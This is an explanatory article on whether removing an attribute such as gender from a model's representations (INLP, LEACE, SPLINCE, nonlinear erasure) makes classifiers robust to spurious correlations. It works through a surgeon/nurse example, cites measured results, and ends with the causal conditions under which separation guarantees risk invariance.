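# Does removing bias from a model's representations make it robust to spurious correlations?

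## What do "debiased" and "robust" mean here?

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into categories. It learns whatever patterns separate the categories in its training data, including patterns that come from how the data was collected and have little to do with the task. If most training photographs of cows show grass, a classifier may learn to use grass to identify cows. Such a pattern is called a spurious correlation, which is an association between a property of the input and the correct category that holds in the training data but may weaken or reverse elsewhere.

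The literature uses "debiasing" for two kinds of work. One edits the numbers that a model computes internally until an unwanted property, such as a person's gender or the background of a photograph, no longer shows in them. The other tries to keep the model's accuracy steady when the association between that property and the label changes. We might expect the editing to keep accuracy steady, because a model can hardly misuse information that it lacks. Testing this requires definitions precise enough to distinguish the two results.

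### From a biography to a prediction

Most modern classifiers are neural networks that we can divide into an encoder and a head. The encoder turns an input, such as a text or an image, into a list of numbers called the representation. The head turns the representation into a prediction. It is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, write the classifier as f(x) = h(φ(x)), where x is the input, φ the encoder and h the head.

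Suppose a model has to tell surgeons from nurses using a short professional biography, x. Profession is the label, Y, and gender is the attribute, A, which is the property the model should not rely on. The training set has 500 biographies of surgeons, 90% of them men, and 500 of nurses, 90% of them women. Combining label and attribute gives four groups: 450 male surgeons, 50 female surgeons, 50 male nurses and 450 female nurses.

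A classifier that used only gender, and predicted "surgeon" for every man and "nurse" for every woman, would be right for 900 of these 1,000 people. At a hospital where each job was half men and half women, it would be right half the time. If the 90% became 10%, it would be right for one person in ten.

The round numbers are close to real ones. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) collected 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations and inferred a binary gender from the text, noting that the binary is a simplification. *Balancing the Scales* (2024) counts 17,236 women among the dataset's 18,971 nurses (91%) and 11,301 men among its 13,273 surgeons (85%). In *Bias in Bios*, a simple classifier trained on the words in each biography recognised 71% of the male surgeons and only 54.5% of the female ones.

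### Where the correlation comes from

An attribute and a label can be correlated in a dataset without either causing the other. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) describe two mechanisms in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Under confounding, a common cause influences both. If the 1,000 biographies had come partly from a military hospital whose staff were mostly men and mostly surgeons, and partly from a community clinic whose staff were mostly women and mostly nurses, the workplace would be the confounder. Under selection, the rule for including cases in the sample creates the correlation. A directory that listed every male surgeon but only the most famous female surgeons would create a correlation between gender and profession even if the population had none.

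Selection of this sort occurs in real training data. *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (2022) observes that women are better represented in Wikipedia's biographies of people from later periods. Among people who have an entry, date and gender therefore correlate. Language models trained on Wikipedia reproduced this correlation, filling a gap in a test sentence with a female pronoun more readily when the sentence contained a later date.

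Confounding and selection can both produce the counts 450, 50, 50 and 450, so we cannot identify the mechanism from the counts alone. We also cannot tell from them whether the link should be called "spurious", because gender may also affect a career causally, through schooling and expectations. Veitch and colleagues leave that judgement to the analyst, who must make it for each application.

### What the representation contains

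One can test whether a representation encodes gender by training a probe, a small second classifier that predicts gender from φ(x) while the encoder stays fixed. A representation is debiased with respect to an attribute if no probe of a stated kind can predict that attribute from it better than chance.

The words "of a stated kind" matter because a more flexible probe may still find a concept, such as gender, that no linear classifier can detect. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) describes making a concept undetectable by any linear classifier as the shared aim of several widely used removal methods.

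A probe's accuracy also depends on its data. If a representation records only a person's profession, a probe can still guess gender with 90% accuracy on the 1,000 training biographies by answering "man" for each surgeon and "woman" for each nurse. On a balanced sample, with as many men as women in each profession, the same representation doesn't help the probe. De-Arteaga and colleagues used balanced data to measure how much a biography reveals about gender without first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr". They trained gender classifiers on 42,000 biographies with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. A word-based classifier reached 65.5% accuracy and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% by chance, so the remaining text still often revealed gender.

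A successful probe shows that a representation contains the information, but not that the head uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) calls this disconnect a main limitation of the method, because the probe and the original model learn separately, and the probe's score may reflect a correlation that the model doesn't use in its own predictions. Calling a representation debiased is therefore a claim only about what it contains.

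### How the predictions behave

Robustness is a property of a classifier's output. A robust classifier stays accurate when the 90% changes to any other value, as long as there are still 500 surgeons and 500 nurses and the way people of each gender and profession write stays the same. Makar and D'Amour use a strict version, risk invariance, which requires the model's expected error to be identical under every such change.

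The usual practical measure is worst-group accuracy. One computes accuracy separately in each of the four groups and reports the lowest:

worst-group accuracy = min over (y, a) of P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, A = a),

where Ŷ is the predicted label. The gender-only classifier scores 90% on average and 0% here, since it gets every female surgeon and every male nurse wrong. The measure has a convenient property. Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can never fall below the lowest of them.

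Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, showed that a model can have high average accuracy and still do much worse on some groups. They built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, mostly waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 showed a waterbird on land. A standard network reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% in its worst group. In a second task, the model had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Words such as "never" were the shortcut, because the writers of the training sentences often used negation to express contradiction. Average accuracy on this task was 82.5%, and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%.

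High worst-group accuracy protects against changes in the sizes of the groups, but not against changes in a group's composition. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of bird species inside a minority group of Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods fell notably.

Three more conditions on predictions come from research on fairness and causality, and each rules out a different kind of dependence on the attribute.

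Independence, also known as demographic parity, requires the same distribution of predictions for men and women:

P(Ŷ = surgeon | A = man) = P(Ŷ = surgeon | A = woman).

A perfect classifier violates independence on the 1,000 biographies because it correctly predicts "surgeon" for 450 of the 500 men but only 50 of the 500 women. Independence is also the condition closest to debiasing in the strict sense. If a representation contains no information about gender on some dataset, every head on top of it must satisfy independence on that dataset, because the representation is the head's only input.

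Separation, or equalized odds, makes the same comparison among people with the same true label:

P(Ŷ = surgeon | A = man, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = surgeon | A = woman, Y = y), for y = surgeon and for y = nurse.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced the criterion and points out that a perfect predictor always meets it. The gap between 71% and 54.5% among real surgeons violates the criterion.

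Counterfactual invariance is about single cases. Write X(a) for the biography that would have existed had the person's gender been a, with everything that gender does not cause left as it was. A classifier is counterfactually invariant if

f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all values a and a′.

The condition is hard to check because nobody observes both biographies. Swapping "she" for "he" is a rough substitute. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped the other explicit markers of gender, between 4.6% and 12.2% of predictions changed, depending on the type of model. They noted that the swap does not show what the model would predict if the person were of the other gender. That would require also changing everything else in the biography that is associated with gender.

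### Four combinations

A model can be debiased or robust without being both, as a small example shows. Suppose an encoder reduces each biography to two numbers. The first is a duties score, based on the words about daily work, which indicates the correct profession for 80% of the people in each of the four groups. The second is a gender number, which is +1 for men and −1 for women. The probe is linear and uses a balanced sample.

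A linear head fitted to the 1,000 training biographies is neither debiased nor robust. In these data, gender favours one profession over the other by nine to one, while the duties score does so by only four to one. Gender outweighs the duties score whenever the two disagree, so every prediction follows gender.

If we keep the same encoder but refit the head on a balanced sample, where gender carries no information about profession, the head gives gender a weight of zero. This classifier is robust because the gender feature doesn't affect any prediction, but it isn't debiased because a probe can still recover gender perfectly from the representation.

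Deleting the gender number gives a classifier that is both debiased and robust, because only the duties score remains, and it works equally well for men and women.

The remaining combination is debiased but not robust. We can build an example by replacing the gender number with two others. The first is +1 for half the men and half the women in each profession, and −1 for the rest. The second equals the first for men and is its opposite for women. Neither number has any linear relation to gender, so a linear probe fitted by ordinary logistic regression gives both a weight of zero and does no better than chance. But their product is +1 for men and −1 for women, which is exactly gender. A head with an extra layer can learn to multiply them, and it then uses the old shortcut again. A linear head can't do this, although linear heads have other problems on skewed training data.

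| Classifier | Probe's accuracy on gender | Accuracy at 90% | Accuracy at 50% | Accuracy at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither debiased nor robust | 100% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Robust, not debiased | 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Debiased and robust | 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Debiased (for linear probes), not robust | 50% | 90% | 50% | 10% |

The two robust classifiers make identical predictions, so measuring accuracy cannot show which of them still encodes gender. A linear probe gives the same result for both debiased classifiers, but the accuracy of one collapses when the spurious correlation no longer holds. On data like the training set, both robust classifiers are ten points less accurate than the one that uses the shortcut, which is why ordinary training tends to produce a classifier that relies on it.

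### One word for two repairs

"Debiasing" is used in two senses. In work on social bias, it means removing a protected attribute from a model, as Holstege and colleagues do when they remove gender from the representations of language models. In work on dataset shortcuts, it means training a model not to rely on them. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) studies methods of this second kind, where the "bias" is a quirk such as the negation words and involves no social group. *DeNetDM* (Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues, 2024) presents a "debiasing method" intended to provide robustness to spurious correlations, and *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (Li, Liu and Hu, 2023) uses "debiased" for a model where the goal is better worst-group accuracy. *On the Interplay between Fairness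 and Explainability* (2023) also applies the word to data, in this case a set of biographies with balanced genders.

"Bias" is used just as loosely. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) state in *Rethinking Debiasing* that they use "spurious correlation" and dataset "bias" interchangeably. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, list dataset bias among the names under which people have studied spurious correlations. One reason for the overlap is that the same attribute can be both protected and a shortcut, as gender is in the biographies. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) uses surgeons and physicians from a dataset whose makers had cut the numbers of female surgeons and male physicians tenfold. It treats gendered words simply as shortcuts to detect.

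The shared vocabulary can lead readers to mistake a result about one property for a result about the other. If "debiased" can mean either that gender is gone from the representation or that accuracy holds up for female surgeons, then debiasing seems to make a model robust by definition. Reporting a separate number for each property avoids this confusion. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports gender leakage (ideally 50%) and worst-group accuracy in separate columns for classifiers built on three language models and the same biographies.

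## How is an attribute removed from a representation?

Researchers remove an attribute from a representation either by training the encoder not to encode it or by editing the output of an already trained encoder. The second approach, called concept erasure, is attractive because it works on large pretrained models without retraining them. The standard methods treat the attribute as a set of labels and make no causal assumptions. They differ mainly in which probes they prevent from recovering the attribute and in how much other information they remove.

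### Deleting the directions a probe uses

In early work on gender in word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, researchers hand-picked the direction to delete, using differences such as "he" minus "she". Later tests showed that much of the gender information remained. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) instead used a probe to find the directions, a method they called iterative null-space projection (INLP).

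INLP trains a linear probe, which for a two-valued attribute has a single list of weights w, and then replaces each representation x by

x − (w·x / w·w) w,

which has no component along w. Every edited vector lies in the probe's null space, the set of vectors for which w·x = 0, so the probe now gives everybody the same score. A new probe may still find gender along other directions. INLP therefore trains one on the edited vectors, deletes its direction too, and continues until no new linear probe does better than always guessing the more common gender. Ravfogel and colleagues call a representation in that state linearly guarded. To build a classifier, they freeze the encoder and retrain the head on the edited vectors.

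They tried this on the 7,500 most male-associated words, the 7,500 most female-associated words, and 7,500 neutral words in a standard set of embeddings. A linear classifier separated the two genders perfectly before the edit, but its accuracy was 49.3% after 35 rounds.

INLP can delete far more than the attribute. When the encoder reduces each of the 1,000 biographies to a duties score and a gender number, the first round of INLP deletes the gender number. But the duties score still matches gender for 74% of the people, because most surgeons in the sample are men, so the next round deletes that too and leaves the head with nothing. Real representations have hundreds of dimensions and the loss is rarely total, but it can be large. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used INLP to remove 18 part-of-speech categories from the representations of the language model BERT.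 After twenty rounds had removed 360 dimensions, a probe could still predict the part of speech better than always guessing the most common one, while their own method needed to remove only 17 dimensions.

Repeated rounds of projection are mostly unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection along the line between the two groups' average vectors. The single projection removed gender information about as well and changed the rest of the representation space less.

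Ravfogel and colleagues point out that linear guarding also holds only over a dataset as a whole. A probe may fail to recover the attribute across all the biographies but still recover it among the nurses. To address this, they trained each round's probe on people from one randomly chosen profession.

### Training the encoder against a probe

Adversarial training changes the encoder itself. It adds a third network, the adversary, which learns to predict the attribute from φ(x). The encoder and the head meanwhile minimise

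task loss − λ × adversary's loss,

so the encoder gains whenever the adversary does badly. The number λ sets how much task accuracy the designer will give up for that.

Adversarial training succeeds when one particular adversary fails to predict the attribute, but another classifier may still be able to. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Elazar and Goldberg in which an attribute looked protected, but newly trained classifiers with the same architecture as the adversary could often still extract it. Ravfogel and colleagues also say that adversarial networks are notoriously hard to train.

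The same adversarial method can remove most of an attribute in one task and little of it in another. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, tested one on tweets written in African-American or Standard American English. They used a probe to predict the author's dialect and scored it by F1, which combines the share of a class that the probe finds with the share of its guesses that are right. When the model's task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, the probe scored 28.7 points above the majority baseline on an ordinary fine-tuned BERT and 21.7 points above it after adversarial training. When the task was sentiment, the margin fell from 18.4 points to 5.2.

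*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* cut the contest down to something more manageable. That 2022 paper introduced RLACE, which freezes the encoder and lets a projection matrix P compete with a linear probe θ. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) writes the game as

min over θ, max over P, of Σₙ ℓ(aₙ, θᵀP xₙ),

where aₙ is the attribute of example n and ℓ the probe's loss. The search for P is awkward because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore searches among all such averages and converts the result into a true projection at the end.

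### Erasing in one step

The linear version of this contest has an exact solution that requires no training. Belrose and colleagues proved that the following statements are equivalent for a representation X and an attribute A with finitely many values:

- No linear predictor of A achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.
- The average of X is the same for every value of A.
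- Every component of X has zero covariance with A.

Suppose a linear model predicts gender from each person's vector using a convex loss, such as the one minimised by logistic or linear regression. Replacing each person's score with the average score for their gender never increases the expected loss. If men and women have the same average vector, their average scores are also the same, so a constant guess would do at least as well as the model. Conversely, logistic regression can exploit any difference between the average vectors.

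Their eraser, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), brings the covariance to zero with the formula

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X]).

W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the centred data so that all directions have equal variance and none are correlated. P projects the whitened data onto the directions that covary with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. LEACE thus subtracts the part of x that is linearly related to the attribute. Of all affine edits (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that reduce the representations' covariance with the attribute to zero, this one changes them least, as measured by mean squared distance.

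We can work this out for the two-number encoder. Code the duties score as +1 when it points to surgeon and −1 when it points to nurse. Its average is then 0.48 for men and −0.48 for women, and LEACE turns each pair of numbers into

(duties − 0.48 × gender, 0).

The gender number is gone, and both genders now average zero on the number that remains. INLP would have deleted both numbers.

The example also shows that the guarantee is narrow. The remaining number is positive for 74% of the men and 26% of the women. Logistic regression would give it a weight of zero when predicting gender, but the rule "man if positive" is right 74% of the time. Equal averages ensure only that a linear classifier can't lower a convex loss by using the number, so using it can still improve accuracy. Such rules can be unusually accurate when the data have only a few possible values, as in this example.

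Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT representations of the biographies in *Bias in Bios*. Logistic regression could no longer recover gender, and accuracy on the 28 professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. RLACE came close to the same result but took about a hundred times as long. For each profession, they also measured the gap between the shares of women and men whom the classifier recognised correctly. With LEACE, the root mean square of these gaps fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier on the erased vectors, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. Preventing linear classifiers from recovering gender therefore does not by itself determine how differently a profession classifier treats men and women who share a profession.

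In a network with many layers, later layers can use information that an edit at one layer leaves in place. Belrose and colleagues therefore fitted LEACE to each layer in turn, feeding the edited output of one layer into the next. They leave open whether a network trained with these edits would learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly instead.

### Keeping the covariance with the label

LEACE makes the smallest edit without regard to the task. When gender and profession are strongly correlated, the direction that it deletes can carry much of the evidence about profession. SPLINCE, the method of Holstege and colleagues, adds a condition to prevent this. Write Σ_XA for the covariance of the representation with the attribute, and Σ_XY for its covariance with the label. SPLINCE looks for a matrix P with

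P Σ_XA = 0 and P Σ_XY = Σ_XY,

and picks the one that changes the representations least. The solution is again a formula:

P = W⁺ V (UᵀV)⁻¹ Uᵀ W.

The columns of U span the whitened directions that have no covariance with the attribute. The columns of V span the space that will contain the edited vectors, which must include the whitened covariance with the label. The formula works only if the whitened covariances with the attribute and the label share no direction, because no matrix can both delete and preserve the same direction.

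For the two-number encoder, SPLINCE produces

(2.78, 3.70) × (duties − 0.48 × gender).

This is the same quantity that LEACE kept, but it is 4.6 times as long and points in a different direction. A linear head can compensate for any such change by adjusting its weights. More generally, Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections delete the same directions, linear heads retrained on them without regularisation make identical predictions, provided the loss has a unique minimum. SPLINCE and LEACE delete the same directions, so in this setting the choice between them does not affect the predictions.

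The choice matters when training penalises large weights, as it usually does. In the example, a head on the SPLINCE vectors reaches any given score with weights 4.6 times smaller, so the penalty suppresses the signal less. The choice also matters when nobody retrains the head, which is normal for a large language model.

Holstege and colleagues tested both cases. For the first, they fine-tuned BERT to recognise professors in *Bias in Bios*, varied how strongly being a professor correlated with gender in the training data, and tested on data where the two were uncorrelated. They erased gender from the last layer and refitted the head with a penalty. The stronger the training correlation, the more SPLINCE outperformed LEACE in average and worst-group accuracy. They found the same pattern when they erased information about language from a classifier of toxic comments in English, German and French.

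For the frozen case, they used Meta's Llama models and sentences about people in various jobs. Each job had a stereotype score (high for "plumber") and a factual score (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). They estimated the factor by which a one-unit rise in each score multiplied the odds of the model continuing with "he" instead of "she", so a factor of 1 would mean no influence. In Llama 2 7B, the stereotype factor fell from 3.59 to 0.85 with LEACE and 0.79 with SPLINCE. The factual factor fell from 15.71 to 12.14 with LEACE but rose to 24.27 with SPLINCE, so SPLINCE amplified the factual signal as well as protecting it. In Llama 3 8B, both methods reduced the factual factor, from 19.02 to 13.43 with SPLINCE and to 7.68 with LEACE.

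The amplification is visible in an experiment on photographs of faces, where the task was to erase smiling from the raw pixels while preserving the presence of glasses. SPLINCE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLINCE can distort representations and sometimes fails in middle layers, and that they have no theory of when keeping the covariance with the label helps.

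Neither method guards the attribute among people with the same label, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is unavoidable. Suppose a score is higher on average for surgeons than for nurses, and most surgeons are men. Men will then have a higher average score than women, unless the score also differs on average between men and women in the same profession. So when a binary label and a binary attribute are correlated, no edit can linearly guard the attribute both overall and within each label while keeping any linear signal about the label.

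One proposed variant of LEACE prevents linear classifiers from predicting the attribute among examples with the same label, but no longer guarantees this across all examples. It was tested on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the label and a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it, as the attribute. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A linear classifier for collapsed lungs scored 0.907 on the original representations, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after the variant. With retrained linear classifiers, SPLINCE scored within 0.009 of LEACE, as we would expect from the theorem about retrained heads.

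### What nonlinear probes still find

Linear erasure gives groups the same average, but they can still differ in every other respect. An extreme case is the earlier pair of numbers whose product equals gender. LEACE would not change them, because each number already has the same average for both genders.

Nonlinear classifiers can also recover gender from real representations after INLP. After 35 rounds, the linear classifier for gendered words was 49.3% accurate, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. On BERT's representations of the biographies, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi found that a nonlinear probe identified gender with 99.6% accuracy before INLP and 94.9% after it.

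One response is to repeat the INLP loop with a stronger probe. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural network to predict the attribute, moves each representation along the network's gradient towards its decision boundary, then repeats the process with a new network. Kernel methods instead apply linear erasure after a fixed nonlinear transformation, but Belrose and colleagues note that erasing with one kernel protects poorly against others. They conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear probe without destroying the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a representation could hold the attribute in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to decrypt it to find the attribute.

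Density matching aims directly at the goal that linear methods approximate, which is to give both groups the same distribution. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learn a projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between the two groups:

MMD² = (average similarity of two men) + (average similarity of two women) − 2 × (average similarity of a man and a woman).

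The similarity of two vectors is close to 1 when they are near each other and falls towards 0 with distance. With this similarity measure, the discrepancy between two distributions is zero only if they are identical. The projection's rank, which is the number of dimensions it keeps, controls how strong the erasure is. In practice, the minimisation left some linear signal behind, so the best version of the method applies LEACE first.

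Strong erasure greatly reduces accuracy on these data, as the table shows for the biographies. Always guessing the more common gender is right about 54% of the time.

| Method | Nonlinear probe's accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.6% | 80.9% | Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi |
| INLP | 94.9% | 77.8% | same |
| Rate-distortion method | 55.6% | 55.8% | same |
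| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | same |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | same |

The rate-distortion method trains a network to spread out the representations of people of the same gender until they are no more similar to one another than to anyone else's. Density matching leaks about as much gender information and loses ten fewer points of accuracy on profession, but it still loses almost fifteen. Part of that loss may be inevitable because gender and profession are correlated in the data. When Saillenfest and Lemberger used density matching to erase dialect from representations of tweets, in a dataset balanced for both dialect and sentiment, the dialect probe's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 57.2% and sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 70.2%. The rate-distortion method did better on both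 measures, at 53.7% and 73.9%.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) assume in *MANCE* that the representations of natural inputs lie on a manifold, a thin, curved region of the space. An edit that leaves this region may damage other information. Their algorithm trains a nonlinear probe and computes, for each representation, the direction that would most change the probe's output. It estimates the local shape of the manifold from the nearest unedited representations, keeps only the part of the direction that runs along the manifold, and takes a step no longer than a set fraction of the distance to those neighbours. After many steps, with a new probe every eight rounds, the attribute should be hard to find. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and a second projection that removes the main difference in covariance between the groups.

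The comparison covered 13 language models with three attributes each, 39 settings in all, and set limits on how much accuracy a control task could lose. Under a one-point limit, a nonlinear probe predicting the removed attribute was on average 18.3 points more accurate than guessing the majority class after LEACE, 14.1 points after INLP and 1.6 points after MANCE++. These averages exclude settings where a method exceeded the limit, which MANCE++ did in six of the 39. Under a three-point limit, the probe's average advantage after MANCE++ was 0.0 points over 37 settings. Gender in the biographies was the hardest attribute to remove. MANCE++ reduced the probe to chance on it for three of the 13 models under the one-point limit and for 12 under a five-point limit.

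That looks far better than density matching, but the two tests differ in ways that favour MANCE++. Avitan and colleagues trained their probes on 7,200 examples, whereas Saillenfest and Lemberger had about 260,000 biographies for training, and a probe with more data can find fainter traces of the attribute. Avitan and colleagues also chose the best editing step for each setting by its leakage on the test data, which makes any method with many steps to choose from look better than it is. They say that their figures measure leakage under one fixed probe and don't guarantee that the attribute is unrecoverable.

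### Entangled features in photographs of birds

If a representation encoded the bird and the background in separate coordinates, deleting the background coordinates would remove the background. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds with three pretrained image models in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023). They located the bird in every training image and calculated how strongly each coordinate responded to the bird and to the background.

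A linear classifier on all 2,048 coordinates of ResNet-50, an older image network, had a worst-group accuracy of 60.2%. Keeping only the 100 coordinates that responded most to the bird raised it to 67.7%. The same procedure brought essentially no improvement for DINOv2, a more recent model, because its coordinates did not divide into some for the bird and others for the background. Knowing exactly where the background was in each picture was therefore not enough to remove it from the representation.

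They then looked for a linear transformation that splits the representation into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background, and a remainder needed to reconstruct the original. A penalty discourages dependence between the bird and background parts. Because bird and background are correlated in the original sample, making the two parts independent there would also remove some information about the bird. They therefore trained the transformation on data resampled to give all four groups equal weight.

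A classifier trained on the bird part alone did much better:

| Model | All coordinates | Bird part | Main 20 directions of bird part | Reference classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 78.7% | 81.7% | 82.9% |
| RegNetY | 83.5% | 87.4% | 90.4% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 88.5% | 93.5% | 94.0% | 94.6% |

The figures are worst-group accuracies. The reference is a linear classifier on the unedited representation, trained on images with equal numbers of land and water backgrounds. Its scores show that the representations already supported a robust linear head, but ordinary training on the skewed sample did not produce one. Training produced a better head after the features were separated. However, the separation itself used group labels and balanced data, so some of the improvement is due to the balancing.

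### Which data the guarantees cover

LEACE and SPLINCE set to zero a covariance calculated from a particular sample. To test how well the erasure carries over to new cases, He et al. applied LEACE to photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new faces from the same collection, linear probes scored between 0.538 and 0.554, and neural network probes scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

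Those new faces still came from the same population. If the association between attribute and label changes, the covariance changes with it, and even a perfectly estimated eraser subtracts the wrong amount. In the biographies example, LEACE subtracted 0.48 × gender because men averaged 0.48 above the mean and women 0.48 below it in a sample where 90% of surgeons were men. At a hospital where each job is half men and half women, there is no difference to cancel, so the same subtraction gives men an average of −0.48 and women an average of +0.48. The guarantees for these methods concern what a probe can recover from the data used for erasure, and they don't extend to a changed test distribution.

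## When does removing the attribute guarantee robustness?

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) proves that when test data come from the same distribution as the training data, removing information about a protected group reduces performance if ordinary training would have encoded that information. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) proved similar limits in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, and their experiments on several types of medical data showed that the value of removal depends on how the bias arose.

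Deleting the gender number from the two-number encoder lowered accuracy from 90% to 80% on data like the training set. Any gain in accuracy must come from test data that differ from the training data, so a guarantee of robustness must specify which differences it covers. The theory specifies these differences through assumptions about what causes what.

### A graph in which label and attribute both produce the input

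Makar and D'Amour study anti-causal prediction, in which the label produces the input. In their example, pneumonia changes how a chest X-ray looks, and so does the patient's sex. They draw this as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, where the label Y and the attribute A each have an arrow to the input X. A dashed line between Y and A means the two are correlated although neither causes the other. The biographies fit the same graph if we assume that gender has no effect on profession, since gender and profession both influence what a biography says.

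The graph comes with two further assumptions. The first is that the label affects the input only through X*, a part of the input that the attribute does not influence and that one can compute from the input. In the biographies, X* is the duties score. The second is that the training data contain every combination of label and attribute that occurs in the test data.

The test data may then differ from the training data in one respect, the share of each gender within each profession:

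P_t(X, Y, A) = P(X | Y, A) · P(Y) · P_t(A | Y).

Only the last factor carries the subscript t, for "target", because only that factor may change.

Makar and D'Amour consider these assumptions plausible for pneumonia because a patient's sex has little effect on how the disease appears in the image. They would not assume the same about age when diagnosing heart disease from electrocardiograms (ECGs), because the same condition looks very different in a child and an adult.

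### Equal errors within each label

Their first proposition is that separation implies risk invariance in this setting. In other words, if a classifier's predictions have the same distribution for men and women with the same true label, its expected loss is the same on every distribution in the family.

To prove it, write R(y, a) for the classifier's average loss among people with label y and attribute a. Changing the number of female surgeons does not change how female surgeons write, so R(y, a) stays the same on every distribution in the family. The total loss is a weighted average of the group losses:

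R_t = Σ_y P(y) · [P_t(man | y) · R(y, man) + P_t(woman | y) · R(y, woman)].

Under separation, male and female surgeons receive the same distribution of predictions. The loss depends only on the prediction and the true label, so R(y, man) equals R(y, woman), and we can call both R(y). The two shares in the brackets add up to one, which leaves

R_t = Σ_y P(y) · R(y).

The shares of men and women no longer appear, so changing them cannot change the loss.

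Suppose one classifier uses gender as a shortcut. It errs on 5% of people in the two majority groups (male surgeons and female nurses) and 40% of people in the two minority groups. A second classifier errs on 15% of every group. If p is the alignment, the share of people who are in a majority group, the first classifier's error is 0.05p + 0.40(1 − p).

| Classifier | Error at 90% alignment | Error at 50% | Error at 10% |
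|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the shortcut | 8.5% | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Equal error in every group | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The shortcut is the better choice whenever the alignment stays above about 71%.

Separation guarantees a constant error, but not a low one. A coin toss satisfies separation and is wrong half the time on every distribution. The guarantee also depends on the overall share of surgeons staying fixed. If a classifier errs on 10% of surgeons and 20% of nurses, regardless of gender, its error is 15% when the professions are equally common and 18% when 80% of people are nurses.

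The converse holds for yes-or-no predictions. The share of women can change independently among surgeons and nurses, so the error rate stays constant only if men and women have equal error rates within each profession, which is separation. For predicted probabilities, separation is stricter than equal average loss, since two different distributions of probabilities can have the same average loss.

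In this setting, removing gender from the representation guarantees robustness if no probe of any kind can predict gender among the surgeons or among the nurses. Every head then satisfies separation, because a head receives only the representation. Every head is therefore risk invariant, even one trained on skewed data.

The guarantee requires removal to work both within each label and against all probes. Linear erasure within each label only makes the groups' average representations equal. Suppose a linear head gives every male surgeon a score of 1, half the female surgeons −1 and the other half 3, and predicts "surgeon" for positive scores. The average score is 1 for both genders, but the head misclassifies half of the female surgeons and none of the male ones.

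### Why the best robust classifier violates independence

Makar and D'Amour's second proposition is that the most accurate risk-invariant classifier predicts the probability of the label given X*, the part of the input that the attribute does not influence.

On the balanced distribution, where label and attribute are independent, the rest of the input adds no information about the label once X* is known, so no classifier can beat the one based on X*. That classifier is also risk invariant, because changing the share of women within each profession doesn't change how X* and Y relate. Any other risk-invariant classifier has the same loss everywhere as on the balanced distribution, so it cannot beat the classifier based on X* anywhere. The classifier based on X* also satisfies separation, since X* depends on profession alone and so has the same distribution for male and female surgeons.

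The supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy therefore depends on which accuracy is the goal. Enforcing separation generally lowers the best achievable accuracy on the training distribution, because the most accurate classifier there uses the attribute and violates separation. It does not lower the best accuracy that holds under every alignment.

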